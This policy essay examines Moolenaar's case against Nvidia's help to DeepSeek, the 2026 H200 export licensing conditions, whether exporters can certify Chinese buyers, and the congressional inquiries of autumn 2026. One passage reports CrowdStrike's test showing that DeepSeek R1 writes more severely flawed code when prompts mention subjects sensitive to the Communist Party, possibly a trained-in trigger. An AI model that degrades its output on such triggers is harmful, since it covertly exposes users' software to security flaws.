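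Moolenaar could reply that the tie does not matter, because if Nvidia's engineers made V3 better or cheaper, every user of V3 and R1 benefited, including the Chinese military. That is true, but the military could have downloaded a competing model instead, such as Alibaba's Qwen or even Meta's Llama. Nvidia's contribution to Chinese military power would then be the advantage of DeepSeek's model over the next best one available, which Moolenaar does not try to estimate.

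The dates support his concession that Nvidia acted in good faith. The help he describes took place in 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the earliest report of military use that he cites appeared in March 2025. The concession is less convincing for later help. When DeepSeek thanked Nvidia for attention kernels in August 2025, the first think tank's analysis had been public for about four months, and the committee's report on DeepSeek had been public for more than three months. Moolenaar does not mention those kernels, although they would have been a better example of a company ignoring warnings.

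### What the H200 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Nvidia still needs a licence to sell H200s to China. The bureau used to presume it would refuse applications, but it now reviews them case by case if the chip and the sale meet certain conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set two limits on the chip itself. One is on total processing performance, the arithmetic score from the earlier export rules.

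| | Limit | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | below 21,000 | about 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth | below 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

The limit on processing performance is more than four times the 4,800 points above which a data-centre chip has needed a licence since October 2023. The H200 also has the H100's full NVLink speed, so a Chinese developer that bought it would not have to work around the H800's slower links.

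The other conditions concern the sale and the buyer:

- **Supply:** the exporter certifies that enough of the chips remain available in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States checks the chips' performance and security.
- **Screening:** the Chinese buyer has procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers.
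- **Military users:** the exporter certifies that the chips will not serve military end users. By Moolenaar's account, the rule also bars licensees from transferring the chips to the military or security services or letting them use the chips remotely.

An end user is whoever uses the chip, whatever the purpose, so a military hospital would be a prohibited customer under the last condition even if it used the chips only to treat patients.

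The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the bureau still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries, as well as transfers within China. H200s come from Taiwan, so before they can go to China they have to travel to the United States for testing, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

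Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau. Nvidia gave nearly the same reason for working with DeepSeek when it spoke of an "ecosystem flywheel".

### Whether an exporter can certify a Chinese buyer

Under the H200 rule, exporters certify that chips will not serve military users. Moolenaar calls this "the very determination NVIDIA was unable to make" and infers from the DeepSeek case that such certificates are unreliable. He argues that if the world's most valuable company could not tell whether its chips would serve military users, smaller exporters have little hope of doing so.

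But Nvidia did not try to make that determination. It needed no licence to sell H800s until October 2023, so it had no application in which to certify anything about its buyers. The case shows that a company that treats a customer as civilian can be surprised later, but not what a proper investigation of DeepSeek would have found in 2024, or whether there was anything to find.

The argument has a bigger gap, because the certificate concerns who uses the chips. The Chinese military can benefit from a civilian company's H200s in several ways, and the condition as Moolenaar describes it does not cover all of them.

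| How the military benefits | Covered by the condition? |
|---|---|
| It obtains the chips from the buyer | Yes |
| It rents computing time on the buyer's chips | Yes, as remote access |
| It sends questions to a chatbot that runs on the buyer's chips | Unclear |
| It downloads a model that the buyer trained on the chips | Apparently not |

The military use of DeepSeek that he describes looks mostly like the last row. If DeepSeek had bought H200s under the rule, trained R1 on them and published it, a military hospital could have downloaded the model without making the exporter's certificate false. DeepSeek is therefore an example of a military benefit that the certificate does not address.

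Moolenaar described a closer precedent in an August letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). He recounts how the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, so in this case the restricted product itself reached a prohibited user. Sophgo had presented the order as its own, which shows that a large, experienced manufacturer can be deceived about its customer.

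The government's response to that case also suggests an alternative to stopping all sales. Under a January 2025 rule, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless one of several exceptions applies. The Commerce Department could similarly presume that a Chinese buyer has military links until the exporter shows otherwise, although this would not stop anyone from downloading a published model.

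Moolenaar also makes an argument that does not depend on DeepSeek. He writes that Chinese law compels all organisations to cooperate with the state's intelligence services, and that the policy of military-civil fusion deliberately removes the line between civilian and military development. A buyer could therefore sign a promise in good faith and later receive an order to break it, which screening before the sale could not detect. Inspections and technical limits on remote access could help, but only if they continue after the sale.

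This argument is better than the inference from DeepSeek, but it supports a stricter policy than the clearer rules Moolenaar requested. If every Chinese company is a potential military user, no guidance could make a certificate reliable, and the consistent policy would be to refuse every licence. Moolenaar comes close to accepting this when he writes that sales to apparently civilian users "will inevitably result in a violation".

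### The two recommendations

Moolenaar's first recommendation was for the Commerce Department to issue guidance on the rule's end-user restrictions. He wanted measures to prevent prohibited users from gaining "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek" (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military). Read literally, this would extend the rule from chips to the models trained on them. The department could do that by refusing H200s to companies that publish their models, but this would affect much of China's AI industry, and Moolenaar does not explicitly propose it. Guidance on online services that run on the chips, the third row of the table, would be easier to write and enforce.

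In his second recommendation, Moolenaar asked the department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services to propose rules on the risks of using Chinese models in the United States, including those from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This explains why he included Nvidia's plan to offer DeepSeek as a NIM, which has little to do with H800s or military users.

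His evidence of danger was CrowdStrike's test of R1. The firm found that the model was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. For example, if 20 of every 100 programs normally had such flaws, up to 30 would have them when the prompt mentioned these subjects.

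Moolenaar acknowledges that CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. Someone might have trained the model to do this, or it might be a side effect of training it to avoid these subjects. The finding is a good reason to check the code R1 writes carefully. It is weaker support for a rule covering Alibaba and Tencent, because Moolenaar cites no such test of their models and most American programmers have no reason to mention Falun Gong when asking for code.

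### What the Commerce Department did

Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 13 February 2026 on both recommendations and on how the department would enforce the H200 rule. Any briefing could have taken place in private. He mentioned neither the request nor the recommendations in his August letter to Kessler.

In that letter he did thank Kessler for guidance the bureau had issued on 31 May. The guidance clarified that licensing requirements apply worldwide to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rules by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. Moolenaar called this "a critical step", but the guidance concerns where a buyer is based, whereas his January recommendation was about keeping the military from benefiting through a civilian buyer.

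The department also worked on security conditions for individual H200 sales, which is closer to what he had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarises testimony that Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave on 2 December. According to the summary, Kessler gave Teter a draft of the conditions, and they shared it with what the committee calls "Chinese military companies", which proposed changes and asked to add two server manufacturers to the sales. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, accused Nvidia of helping companies such as Alibaba negotiate.

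Consulting buyers is not improper in itself, because a condition that no customer can meet amounts to a ban. The consultation may have weakened the safeguards, depending on which changes the companies wanted and which the department accepted. The episode is still awkward for the department because, if the committee's label is accurate, companies with military links helped write the conditions meant to keep the chips from military users.

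By November the department had approved some sales. The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the House Ways and Means Committee wrote to Lutnick that the buyers included companies with government and military ties, some of them "cutout" firms with no physical presence at their listed addresses. They called the tariff arrangement an unconstitutional export tax and asked Lutnick to preserve his records.

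If the Democrats are right about the buyers, their letter supports Moolenaar's distrust of the certificates better than the DeepSeek case does. But an exporter or a licensing officer can check before a sale whether a buyer's office is empty. The letter would therefore show that they didn't check carefully enough, which doesn't mean that Chinese buyers are impossible to assess.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia after the letter

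On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips for an AI model. Moolenaar cited it in his December letter to Lutnick, but in January he supported the same charge only with his committee's April 2025 report. The Information's report came out a year after V3 and describes what DeepSeek was doing at the time, so it is not evidence about the chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

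Nvidia's later code also does not show whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. The kernels that Nvidia gave DeepSeek in August 2025 run on Blackwell, but customers outside China were already running DeepSeek's models on Blackwell systems, and Nvidia had its own reasons to make those models run well.

DeepSeek's reported plan to launch V4 on a Huawei processor shows another limit of controls on American chips. China's military can use a model that runs on Chinese chips regardless of the H200 rule. However, a developer may train a model on other chips before running it on Huawei's, and a large supply of H200s might help DeepSeek most with training.

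### The inquiries of autumn 2026

From late October, Congress turned its attention to another Nvidia customer, Megaspeed. The Singapore computing company had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). US authorities are investigating whether it smuggled chips to China, which it denies. The inquiry also concerns Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who, according to US officials, had contact with Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

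Huang briefly lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive over the affair. Senators still called him chief executive in a letter of 11 November, but a day later the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) described him as the former chief executive. On 18 November the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce* referred to Colette Kress as interim chief. Huang was back in office when he testified in December. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) gives 23 November as the date of his resignation, but the earlier letters show he had already left, so it may be the date of his return.

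Neither Huang's written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December nor the published summaries of his House interview mention DeepSeek. The summaries cover only a small part of the interview, so someone may have asked about the company.

Some of what Huang said bears on Moolenaar's doubts about certificates. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he testified that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, was not familiar with military uses of the company's technology, and would defer to the government on such questions. The letter's evidence concerns DeepSeek's models, so it does not contradict him about the chips. But the H200 rule requires the exporter to vouch for its customers, and a company that leaves military questions to the government is poorly placed to do that.

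In his Senate statement, Huang said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee export controls. He also described Fleet Intelligence, software that helps detect smuggled chips. These measures could make it harder to divert chips to a prohibited user, but none of them would reveal who downloads a model.

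Huang also conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, the recipient of Moolenaar's January letter, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
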